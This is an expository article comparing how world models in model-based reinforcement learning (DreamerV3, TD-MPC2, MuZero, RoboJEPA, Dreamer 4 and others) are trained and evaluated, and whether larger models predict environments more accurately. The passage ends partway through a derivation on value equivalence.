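# Model Size and World-Model Accuracy in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

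## World models in reinforcement learning and what it means for one to be accurate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to an action and usually how much reward will follow. The agent uses these predictions to choose actions, or to practise on simulated experience when real experience is slow or expensive to gather. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, matched the strongest game-playing programs at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. These results show how well the agents performed their tasks. How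 closely an agent's world model matches the environment is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what is measured.

### The loop and the parts of a world model

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, write it as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R, \gamma)$. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t \in \mathcal{S}$ and the agent takes an action $a_t \in \mathcal{A}$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ then gives the next state and the reward function $R$ gives a number, the reward $r_t$. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps states to actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

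$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. The score that researchers report is usually simpler, the plain sum of rewards that the agent collects in the real environment over an episode of fixed length.

A good running example is CartPole swing-up, a simulated task in the DeepMind Control Suite. A cart slides along a rail with a pole hinged to it. The pole starts out hanging down, and the agent has to swing it upright and balance it by pushing the cart left or right. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) describes the state with five numbers: the cart's position, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the velocities of the cart and pole. An agent that works from a camera instead receives an observation, such as a 64-by-64-pixel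 colour image. A single image does not show how fast the pole is moving, so *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz et al., 2026) gives its model three frames at a time.

The encoder is a network that turns the observations so far into a vector called the latent state. The latent dynamics, another network, takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. A reward head predicts the reward from the latent state. Some agents also have a decoder, which is trained to reconstruct the observation from the latent state. Feeding each predicted latent state back into the latent dynamics with another action produces a rollout, which is a simulated future. An error at the first step becomes part of the input to the second, so a model that is very accurate one step ahead can still be useless thirty steps ahead.

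Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) contrast two senses of "world model" in their survey *World Models*. The narrow sense, used in model-based reinforcement learning, is a learned transition function plus a reward predictor. The broader sense also includes general-purpose simulators and video generators. The narrow sense is easier to work with here because each prediction has a true answer to check it against.

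### One training cycle of DreamerV3

DreamerV3 has all the parts just listed. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and a peer-reviewed version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature.

The cycle begins with a policy network, the actor, sampling actions in the real environment without lookahead. The agent saves the observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer that holds up to five million entries. Each training batch contains 16 sequences of 64 steps drawn from this buffer.

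The agent next fits its world model to those sequences. The model is a recurrent state-space model, which splits the latent state into a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t).$$

The middle expression is the encoder, which has the current observation $x_t$ as an input. The last is the dynamics predictor, which does not, so its output is a forecast of what the encoder will produce once the observation arrives. Three further heads take $h_t$ and $z_t$ and predict the reward $r_t$, a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues, and the observation itself. The training loss is a weighted sum over time steps,

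$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_t \left(1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\right)\right],$$

with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\right]\right),$$

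$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}\left[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\right]\right).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and sg ("stop-gradient") marks a quantity that training holds fixed in that term. The prediction loss trains the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, the reward and the continuation flag. The dynamics loss and the representation loss contain the same divergence and differ only in what they hold fixed. The dynamics loss moves the forecast towards the encoder's output, which is held fixed. The representation loss instead adjusts the encoder, with the forecast fixed, so that its latent states become easier to forecast.

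That last pressure is a bit dangerous, since a representation is easiest to predict when it contains very little information. Hafner and colleagues give the representation loss a tenth of the weight. They also add the $\max(1, \cdot)$ in both formulas, called free bits, which switches a term off once its divergence falls below one nat (about 1.44 bits).

The dynamics loss compares the forecast with the encoder's output one step ahead, using a memory $h_t$ that real observations have updated through the previous step. No term directly penalises drift over a long rollout. At each step, the prediction loss covers one number for the reward and 12,288 for a 64 by 64 colour image. Reconstruction seems to be the main influence on the latent state. When Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients from reaching it, performance across 14 tasks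 depended mainly on reconstruction.

The remaining step trains the actor and a critic, a network that estimates the return still to come. Starting from the latent states of replayed observations, the actor proposes an action, the latent dynamics predict the next latent state, the reward head predicts a reward, and so on for about 15 steps. These are imagined rollouts, and no new observation enters them. The critic stands in for everything beyond the last step, through a target $G_t$ that mixes predicted rewards with the critic's own values $v_t$. At the last imagined step, $T$, the target is just the critic's value, $G_T = v_T$. Working backwards from there, the target at each earlier step is

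$$G_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left[\lambda\,G_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,v_t\right],$$

with $\gamma = 0.997$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The critic learns to predict these targets, and the actor learns to make actions with high targets more likely, with a small bonus for staying random enough to explore. The critic also trains on replayed sequences with their real rewards, at a loss weight of 0.3, which helps where rewards are hard to predict. Then the updated actor gathers more experience and everything repeats (in practice the steps run side by side). The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) files this under background planning, because the model is at work during training and the agent acts without consulting it for a plan.

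### TD-MPC2, MuZero and joint-embedding models

TD-MPC2 does without the decoder. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control, so they train the latent state on the things that a planner needs. With encoder $h$, predicted next latent state $z'_t$, predicted reward $\hat{r}_t$ and predicted value $\hat{q}_t$, the loss over a short rollout is

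$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^t \left(\|z'_t - \mathrm{sg}(h(s'_t))\|_2^2 + \mathrm{CE}(\hat{r}_t, r_t) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat{q}_t, q_t)\right).$$

Here $s'_t$ is the next input from the environment, CE is cross-entropy, a loss for predictions sorted into bins, and $\lambda$ gives later steps less weight. To act, the agent samples many action sequences, rolls each one out in latent space, and scores it by its predicted rewards plus the predicted value of the final latent state. It shifts its sampling towards the better sequences and repeats this a few times. It then carries out the first action and plans again at the next step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, with robustness and transfer between tasks still open problems.

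In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) go further with MuZero. They unroll its model for five hypothetical steps in training and penalise errors in its predictions of the reward, the value and the policy (which move the search will favour) at each step. The reward target is the observed reward. The value target is the sum of the next several observed rewards and the search's estimate of the rest. The policy target, as He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) explain in *What model does MuZero learn?*, is the share of visits each action received in a tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. No term in the loss compares a predicted latent state with an encoded one, and Schrittwieser and colleagues state explicitly that the hidden state need not match the true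 state of the environment. They aim for value equivalence, which roughly means that the model gives the right values even if it gets other things wrong.

Joint-embedding models leave out the reward. LeWorldModel, from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, learns from recorded images and actions, and its loss is the squared error in predicting the next latent state plus a regulariser:

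$$\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

With the first term alone, the model would collapse, because the encoder could reduce the prediction error to zero by mapping every image to the same vector. SIGReg prevents this by pushing the latent states $Z$ towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. To use the trained model for control, one encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose rollout ends near that encoding.

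| Agent | Loss on the observation | Loss on the next latent state | Loss on the reward | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Actor trained on imagined rollouts |
| TD-MPC2 | No | Yes | Yes, plus value | Planning in latent space |
| MuZero | No | No | Yes, plus value and policy | Tree search |
| LeWorldModel | No | Yes | No | Planning towards a goal image |

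So it would be odd to apply one accuracy measure to all four and interpret the results the same way. LeWorldModel doesn't predict rewards, so its reward accuracy can't be measured. MuZero's loss has no term for how closely rollouts match the encoder's output, so a model whose rollouts drift away from that output isn't failing at its training objective, though it may still be worse for some other purpose.

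### Return, reward accuracy, rollout accuracy and representation quality

Return is what the agent earns in the real environment. Reward accuracy is how closely the model's predicted rewards match the true ones. Rollout accuracy is how closely the latent state the model predicts many steps ahead matches the one the encoder infers from what actually happened. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure it with latent rollout consistency (LRC), where 100% is perfect. Representation quality is how much of the true state one can recover from the latent state. The standard test is a probe, a small network trained on the frozen latent states to predict a known quantity such as the pole's velocity.

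A world model can predict reward accurately and still predict future states poorly. Suppose the reward is 1 while the pole is within a few degrees of upright and 0 otherwise, and the encoder keeps the pole's angle but drops its velocity. The reward head can compute the current reward from the angle without error. But a pole passing through horizontal on its way up gets the same latent state as one on its way down, so the latent dynamics cannot predict which way the pole will move, and a velocity probe recovers almost nothing. Early in training, the reward head can be accurate without even using the angle, because the pole hangs down nearly all the time and a head that always outputs zero is right on nearly every step.

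A model can also predict rewards inaccurately without affecting the return. If its predicted rewards and values are all twice the true ones, the ranking of plans stays the same, so the return does not change.

Suppose the floor has a different colour in each episode and the encoder records only that colour. The colour never changes within an episode, so rollouts are perfect at any horizon even though the latent state contains nothing about the pole. This failure is related to collapse but milder, and it is why Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider insist on using probes alongside rollout scores. Conversely, an encoder might keep all five state variables exactly while the latent dynamics have gravity slightly wrong. Every probe then succeeds at every observed moment, but thirty steps into a rollout the imagined pole is out of phase with the real one.

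Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed such cases deliberately. They took a planner for CartPole swing-up that used the true simulator as its model, without any learning, and added noise to chosen parts of the system. When they added noise to the dynamics and left the state variables unchanged, probes recovered the state perfectly throughout, while return fell along with rollout accuracy. They then repeated the test after passing the state through an invertible nonlinear transformation. A linear probe now did badly even without noise, although the information was intact and a nonlinear probe still recovered it, so a verdict on representation quality depends partly on the probe. Finally, they kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoder. Rollout accuracy collapsed because the rollout amplified small errors in its starting point, while probes stayed accurate and return could stay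 high.

Return can plausibly stay high even when a model's predictions thirty steps ahead are inaccurate, because a controller that replans from a fresh observation at every decision never acts on a prediction made thirty steps earlier. It mostly needs the model to rank better actions above worse ones.

Return can also be low when the model is good, because return depends on the planner or policy as well. Swinging the pole up requires pumping it back and forth, and a planner that looks only a fraction of a second ahead may never find the upright position. Schmidt and colleagues' reward-free model, world2vec, reached an LRC of about 98% one second ahead, averaged over three environments, but scored only 232 out of 1,000 on CartPole when they planned with it. DreamerV3 averaged 52% on the same measure and scored 899 on CartPole. The two use quite different controllers, so this comparison doesn't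 test whether accuracy helps, but it does show that one cannot infer rollout accuracy from a task score, whether high or low.

### What "scale" can refer to

A claim that larger agents have better world models is really several claims, since different things can grow.

Parameters can go into the encoder or into the latent dynamics. Maes and colleagues put about 5 million in LeWorldModel's encoder and about 10 million in its predictor. The main world2vec model of Schmidt and colleagues is far smaller and has more parameters in the encoder (221,000) than in the dynamics (42,000). If the encoder loses the pole's velocity, adding parameters to the dynamics will not recover it.

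Most scaling experiments do not separate the accuracy of the world model from the capability of the actor. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 at six sizes from 12 million to 400 million parameters, using one setting that widens the encoder, decoder, recurrent memory, reward head, actor and critic together. The random part of the latent state also grows, from 16 codes per latent variable to 96. Scores rose steadily with size, but the improvement could come from a more accurate model or from a more capable actor.

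The amount of training data can also vary. The DreamerV3 benchmarks range from 400,000 environment steps on one set of Atari games to 200 million on another. Training compute can grow without more data, and Hafner and colleagues control this through the replay ratio, the number of time steps the agent trains on for each one it collects. On Atari, a ratio of 32 means one gradient step per 128 environment steps, or about 1.5 million gradient steps over a full run. Higher ratios also raised scores. Training can also cover more tasks. Hansen and colleagues trained a single TD-MPC2 agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks, using a learned vector to identify the task for the network. They report that simply enlarging the earlier TD-MPC and its data often made performance worse, so this kind of scaling needs the right architecture to help.

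### Online and offline learning

DreamerV3 and MuZero learn online, meaning the agent gathers its own data as it trains. TD-MPC2 also learns online when it trains on a single task. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed beforehand. LeWorldModel is designed to learn offline, and Maes and colleagues do not require the recorded behaviour to be good as long as it covers the dynamics well enough. The 80-task TD-MPC2 agent also learned offline, from existing datasets generated by policies of very mixed skill.

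This affects how to interpret a measurement of accuracy. An online agent that gets good at CartPole fills its buffer with upright poles and sees fewer wild swings, so its model has less recent training on them. He et al. found a similar effect in MuZero agents trained on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, where the model's value predictions got worse as the policy being evaluated moved further from the one that had collected the data. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider test their models on 1,000 episodes of random actions, chosen to cover the state space broadly. This is a fair test of a general model of the pole, but a rather harsh one for an agent whose policy would avoid many of those states.

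Online data collection also complicates comparisons of model size. A larger agent that learns faster collects different data from a smaller one, so by the end of training the two differ in training data as well as size. Training both on the same fixed dataset removes that difference, but then neither agent can collect the observations that would correct its mistakes.

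## The case that larger world models are more accurate

In the largest experiment to train world models of different sizes on one fixed dataset, prediction error fell as training compute grew, along a curve regular enough to forecast a bigger model's accuracy before it was trained. Control also improved. On this view, world models are inaccurate mostly because they are small or undertrained, and failures in agents with a few million parameters are weak evidence about agents a thousand times larger.

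### RoboJEPA's scaling law

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026), a paper from Meta, trained joint-embedding world models for robots at eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The training data combined 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot and about 6,700 hours of robot operation. Some datasets include footage from several cameras at once, which brings the total to about 15,000 hours of video.

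Every model uses the same frozen encoder, an existing video network called V-JEPA 2.1, which turns each camera image into a grid of feature vectors. The models differ in size only in their latent dynamics, a transformer that predicts the features of the next frame from the features of recent frames, the robot's actions and readings of its pose. The training loss contains no reward term. Half of it is the error of one-step predictions, and the other half is the error of rollouts, in which the model continues from its own output. This loss therefore penalises drift directly, unlike DreamerV3's.

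To measure accuracy, the team took a recording from a scene absent from the training data. They gave the model the opening observation and the robot's actual actions, rolled it out for nine steps, and compared the predicted features with those the encoder computed from the real video. The score $L$ is the average absolute difference between the two. Like LRC, it measures rollout accuracy, but as an error instead of a percentage. The test used DROID, a set of recordings of a real robot arm, and RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. Other scenes from both sources were in the training data, so the test covers new scenes but not new kinds of robot.

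A large model trained briefly can be worse than a small one trained for a long time. For each compute budget, the team therefore kept the lowest error that any size achieved, and these points form what they call the compute-optimal frontier. No single size stays on it throughout. They fitted four candidate curves to the frontier of the models with up to 2 billion parameters and checked which curve best predicted the models with 4 and 8 billion. The best was

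$$L(C) = A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C} + E.$$

$C$ is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps, used in training. $E$ is the irreducible error, which the curve approaches as $C$ grows. $A$ sets the scale of the error above $E$, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how quickly it shrinks. When $\gamma = 0$, this is an ordinary power law. A positive $\gamma$ makes the rate of improvement change with compute.

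To find that rate, subtract $E$ from both sides and take logarithms:

$$\ln(L - E) = \ln A + \alpha \ln C - \gamma (\ln C)^2.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\ln C$ gives the local slope,

$$\frac{d \ln(L-E)}{d \ln C} = \alpha - 2\gamma \ln C,$$

which is roughly the percentage change in the reducible error, $L - E$, for each extra one per cent of compute.

The slope and the exponent in the original formula can have opposite signs. For RoboCasa, the fitted values are $\alpha = 1.761$, $\gamma = 0.02105$, $A = 1.66 \times 10^{-17}$ and $E = 0.1709$. At $C = 10^{22}$, $\ln C$ is about 50.66, so the exponent is $1.761 - 0.02105 \times 50.66 \approx 0.69$, while the slope is $1.761 - 0.0421 \times 50.66 \approx -0.37$. The error falls with more compute despite the positive exponent because the exponent shrinks as $C$ grows, and this outweighs the growth of $C$.

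As a worked extrapolation, take $C = 10^{23}$, slightly more than the $9.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs of the largest run. Here $\ln C \approx 52.96$, and

$$\ln(L - E) \approx -38.637 + 93.262 - 59.039 = -4.414.$$

So $L - E \approx 0.012$ and $L \approx 0.183$. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Local slope | Reducible error $L - E$ | Total error $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
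| $10^{20}$ | −0.18 | 0.113 | 0.284 |
| $10^{21}$ | −0.27 | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| $10^{22}$ | −0.37 | 0.032 | 0.203 |
| $10^{23}$ | −0.47 | 0.012 | 0.183 |
| $10^{24}$ | −0.57 | 0.004 | 0.175 |

The slope gets steeper, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the reducible error than the one before, but there is less reducible error left to remove. Increasing compute from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ cuts the reducible error by about 60% but the total error by only about 10%.

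The forecasts for the two largest models were close. On RoboCasa the curve missed by 0.0014, compared with 0.0037 for an ordinary power law, and on DROID it missed by 0.0006, compared with 0.0020. But Zholus and colleagues chose this curve because it predicted those models best, so they used the same models to select the curve and to test it. Forecasting a still larger model would be a cleaner test.

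The floor is also less certain than the fitted constant suggests. The ordinary power law gives a floor of 0.075 on RoboCasa instead of 0.171, and it predicts an error of about 0.153 instead of 0.175 at $10^{24}$ FLOPs. However, the best two of the four curves both have a floor of about 0.17. The formula also doesn't make sense below about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, where its slope is positive and more compute would increase the error. It is a good description of the range that the team studied and perhaps of somewhat larger models.

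Zholus and colleagues conclude that RoboJEPA is close to saturation on its present data, which is repeated several times during training. They expect further progress to require a larger and more varied set of robot data, not just more parameters. Their claim therefore concerns compute, model size and data together. Increasing size alone can even reduce accuracy when data is scarce, as it did in an Atari study.

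### From prediction error to planning

RoboJEPA has no actor or critic. To control a robot, a planner encodes a photograph of the desired outcome and searches for actions much as TD-MPC2's planner does. It scores each rollout by how close the final features are to the photograph's. The team kept the planner's settings the same across model sizes, so any improvement in control must come from the latent dynamics. RoboJEPA is therefore better evidence about the world model than DreamerV3's size comparison, where the actor and critic grow too.

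In the RoboCasa simulator, moving the gripper to a target position began to work at about $10^{20}$ FLOPs, and moving it there while holding an object began to work at about $3 \times 10^{20}$. Models with 50 to 100 million parameters were enough for both tasks. Performance levelled off early because the planner could solve them by moving towards the goal at every step.

Harder tasks did not fit the pattern at first. In one, a kitchen appliance stood between the gripper and its target, so the planner had to find a way around it. Reward rose only weakly with compute, and smaller models often beat larger ones. For example, a 300-million-parameter model did better than a billion-parameter one. The nine-step prediction error of these same models had followed the scaling law, so a smooth fall in that error evidently did not guarantee better planning.

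Zholus and colleagues blamed the training rollouts, which had been only two steps long. They repeated the final phase of training with ten-step rollouts and added higher-resolution images. The new recipe lowered the estimated floor and gave lower prediction error for the same compute past about $10^{21}$ FLOPs. Reward on the obstacle task now rose regularly with size and compute. Models below 300 million parameters still left the gripper stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. The ability to get round it began to improve rapidly at about $10^{21}$ FLOPs and levelled off at about $10^{22}$. Since the rollouts and the image resolution changed together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But the floor of the first curve was clearly not fixed by the robot data, because a different way of training lowered it.

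The last simulated task was to push an object towards a target. The robot's starting and goal poses were identical, so the goal image differed from the starting image only in the object's position. To plan a push, the model had to predict that the arm would move the object. Only models with 2, 4 or 8 billion parameters solved the task, and only when trained with more than about $10^{22}$ FLOPs. The team describe this amount of compute as a threshold that applies regardless of model size. The criterion was rather lenient, since a trial counted as a success if the object moved towards its target at all.

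The trend also held on a real Franka robot arm. The 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67% of trials, compared with 60% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and lifted them in 50%, compared with 30%. It picked up an object and placed it elsewhere in 27% of trials, compared with 21%, although its average progress through that task was lower (42% compared with 49%). Models below 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. For each size, the team used the checkpoint with the most training compute, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of size from that of compute.

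This is good evidence for the position because the models became both more accurate and more useful with no reward to exploit and no learned policy to compensate for their mistakes. The pushing task also suggests why evidence from small models could mislead. A researcher who stopped at $10^{21}$ FLOPs would have concluded that such models don't learn how objects respond to contact, but the same design did learn this with ten times the compute.

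### Power laws in games, and the Dreamer agents

Such regularities also appear outside robotics. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) found that the types of power law familiar from language models also arise in world modelling and in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy recorded behaviour. One such law relates a compute budget to the model size that makes the best use of it. According to Zholus and colleagues, most of this work used games and simulated environments.

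Pearce and colleagues also found that the coefficients depend heavily on the task, the architecture and the tokenizer, which converts an image into the units that the model predicts. Suppose compute, $C$, is proportional to parameters times data, and the best model size grows as $C^{0.5}$ with one tokenizer and as $C^{0.7}$ with another (these exponents are invented). With a hundred times the compute, the best model would have ten times the parameters and use ten times the data with the first tokenizer, but about 25 times the parameters and only four times the data with the second. A team that applied the first tokenizer's scaling rule to the second would train a model that was too small.

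The form of a power law seems to carry over from one kind of world model to another much better than its constants do. The constants fitted to RoboJEPA are of little use for predicting how fast DreamerV3 would improve, and errors measured in the units of two different tokenizers aren't directly comparable.

The DreamerV3 results are more indirect evidence. Hafner and colleagues report that across six model sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, larger agents scored higher and needed less interaction with the environment to solve a task. They present model size and training budget as predictable ways to improve performance. The higher scores and the data efficiency are both gains in return, since data efficiency here means reaching a given score in fewer environment steps. Neither was measured by comparing the world model's predictions with what happened.

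A supporter of the position could reply that DreamerV3's actor learns from imagined rollouts and could hardly improve if those rollouts were badly wrong. Some of the gain probably does come from better prediction, but finding out how much would require measuring the rollout accuracy of all six models on the same test episodes.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) directly tested the accuracy of the world model in a later agent, Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4 learns Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without access to the game during training. It has 2 billion parameters, with 400 million in a tokenizer that compresses video frames and 1.6 billion in the latent dynamics model.

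In the most telling test, a person used a mouse and keyboard to attempt tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, while the model generated the video in real time. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4, but only five in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model that tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. The test is demanding because the player chooses the actions, so a model that can only produce plausible footage of typical play will fail when the player does something else. However, the test covered only 16 tasks, and Dreamer 4's memory reaches back only 9.6 seconds and items in its inventory sometimes changed without cause.

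A second test compared the model's output with held-out recordings. Given 320 frames of context and the player's real actions, the model generated the next 16 steps. The team scored these with peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of how closely two images match pixel by pixel, and with a measure of structural similarity. They used the test to see how results changed with the number of hours of training video that had recorded actions. Compared with using no action labels, labelling 100 of the 2,541 hours produced 85% of the PSNR gain from labelling all of them, and all of the gain in structural similarity.

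The third measure, Fréchet video distance, compares the statistics of generated and real videos, and lower values are better. A series of design changes lowered it from 306 to 57. It measures how realistic the footage is, so it is a weaker test of whether the model responds correctly to a particular action.

None of these experiments varies the number of parameters. The closest one raises the number of tokens that represent each frame from 64 to 128 and then 256, which lowered the video distance from 91 to 66 and then 57. Hafner and colleagues describe this as adding capacity, but it changes how finely the model represents a frame, not its parameter count. Comparing Dreamer 4 with competing models doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because their architectures, training methods and context lengths also differ. Neither Lucid-v1, with 1.1 billion parameters, nor Oasis, with 500 million,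 completed any of the 16 tasks.

Dreamer 4 shows that a large world model can be accurate enough to learn from. The team first trained a policy to imitate the recorded players, then improved it by reinforcement learning inside the model, keeping the model's transformer fixed. In the real game, this raised the share of episodes in which the agent made an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%, and produced the first diamonds, in 0.7% of episodes. A policy that had exploited errors in the model would have got worse at the real game.

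### When better prediction stops improving control

Proponents argue that larger models predict better and that better prediction improves control. The following two robot studies support the first claim and complicate the second.

In *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling*, Tharwat, Nasser and colleagues (2025) used DreamerV3 world models of different sizes to pretrain a robot policy. They first trained the policy and world model together on videos of people handling everyday objects. The policy took a video frame and an instruction and produced a series of latent actions, vectors that stand in for the people's unrecorded actions. The world model learned to predict the following frames from these vectors. The team then discarded the world model and trained the policy on robot demonstrations.

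As the world model grew from 1 million to 100 million parameters, the PSNR of its predictions rose from 17.65 to 23.75. PSNR is logarithmic, so this is roughly a fourfold drop in squared pixel error. The policy's success rate on a set of long manipulation tasks rose much less, from 86.7% to 91.0%. It reached 91.0% with the 50-million-parameter world model and stayed there with the 100-million-parameter one, even though PSNR was still rising. A policy without world-model pretraining succeeded 89.0% of the time, so pretraining with the smallest world models lowered the success rate.

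The plateau may have occurred partly because success rates around 90% leave little room for improvement. Tharwat and colleagues suspect that the larger models needed more video, since they had used only a tenth of the dataset. They also point out that a loss on pixels rewards accurate backgrounds as much as accurate motion, so some of the gain in PSNR may have been irrelevant to the robot. Because the world model was used only during pretraining, the experiment measures how useful it is for that purpose and provides little evidence about an agent that plans with its model at every step.

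In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) did plan with their model, which they trained on internet videos that also lack recorded actions. One network compares two successive frames and infers a latent action that accounts for the difference, and the world model predicts the second frame from the past and that latent action. The team limited how much information the latent action could carry, either by adding noise or by pushing most of its entries towards zero, so that it couldn't simply contain the second frame. A small network then translated real robot commands into latent actions so that a planner could use the model.

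Larger models predicted the internet videos better, but when the team planned movements of a robot arm, size helped mainly in the version with noisy latent actions. Longer training gave the clearest improvement, and more data made no significant difference. Rollout quality was also an imperfect guide to planning performance, since the noisy latent actions that gave the best plans came with relatively poor rollouts. A lower prediction error could reflect a more informative latent action instead of better prediction of that action's effects, because the network that infers the latent action has access to the true next frame.

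Garrido and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too simple to reveal the benefits of scale. The arm only had to reach a given position, and the planner looked three steps ahead. RoboJEPA supports this explanation, since reaching was also the skill that levelled off earliest there, while pushing an object needed about a hundred times as much compute. So the flat results make the link between accuracy and control conditional on the task, but don't refute it. Once a model is accurate enough for the decisions a task requires, more accuracy doesn't improve control.

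### What a frozen encoder rules out

RoboJEPA's measurements are clean largely because its encoder is frozen. All eight model sizes predict the same features, so their errors can be compared directly. If each model had trained its own encoder, each would have had a different target, and a model could have lowered its error by making its features easier to predict. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder produces the same features for every input.

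But freezing the encoder also fixes the quality of the representation. RoboJEPA can show that the dynamics model improves as it alone grows, but not whether a representation trained on reward would keep its quality in a larger model. V-JEPA 2.1 learned its features from video and was never trained on reward. In an agent like MuZero, by contrast, the encoder learns only from errors in the predicted reward, value and policy. A larger encoder of this kind might keep more of the environment's state, or it might just fit the same few targets more closely.

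A low $L$ shows only that the model predicts the features well. The floor $E$ is also a distance between features, so a model that reached it could still miss information about the scene.

Early in the project, Zholus and colleagues found that models built on the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder improved predictably with scale, whereas models built on its predecessor, V-JEPA 2, did not. The choice of encoder can therefore determine whether a larger dynamics model is worth training, even when the encoder stays fixed. This makes it risky to assume the same scaling law would hold for an encoder trained using reward.

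The other experiments leave the same gap. Garrido and colleagues kept their encoder frozen, and they note that its features were not designed for prediction. Dreamer 4 trains its tokenizer to reconstruct images, then freezes it while training the dynamics model. Tharwat and colleagues trained the world model's encoder at every size, but on video without rewards. DreamerV3 trains its encoder using both rewards and image reconstruction, but the reported benefits of size are higher returns.

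## The case that an agent needs only a model of what affects reward

An encoder that learns only from reward will probably drop some of what it sees. On a second view, that loss need not be a defect, because a model has limited capacity and should use it on whatever changes the value of the agent's choices, ignoring the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that manages a communications network with drones. A model that accurately predicts the users' coordinates but not the delays they will experience is no use for this job. One that predicts service quality and energy cost may be useful even though it could not simulate the network.

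### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues gave the position its standard mathematical form in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They objected to the usual practice of training a model to predict transitions without considering how a planner will use it.

Their definition rests on the Bellman operator, which is the basic step in many planning methods. Let $v$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. For a policy $\pi$, the operator produces a new function,

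$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi,\, S' \sim p}\left[r(s, A) + \gamma v(S')\right].$$

This is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted value that $v$ assigns to the next state. Applying the operator repeatedly to any starting $v$ converges to $v_\pi$, the policy's true value function. Using a learned model's rewards $\tilde{r}$ and transition probabilities $\tilde{p}$ in the formula gives the model's operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$.

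Now choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$. The model is value equivalent to the environment for those sets if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

A planner that only ever uses these policies and functions would compute the same numbers with the model as with the environment itself.

The class of acceptable models shrinks as either set grows. To see why, suppose the model already has the right rewards. The condition then becomes, for each state $s$,

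$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \left[\tilde{p}(s' \mid s, a) - p(s' \mid s, a)\right] v(s') = 0.$$

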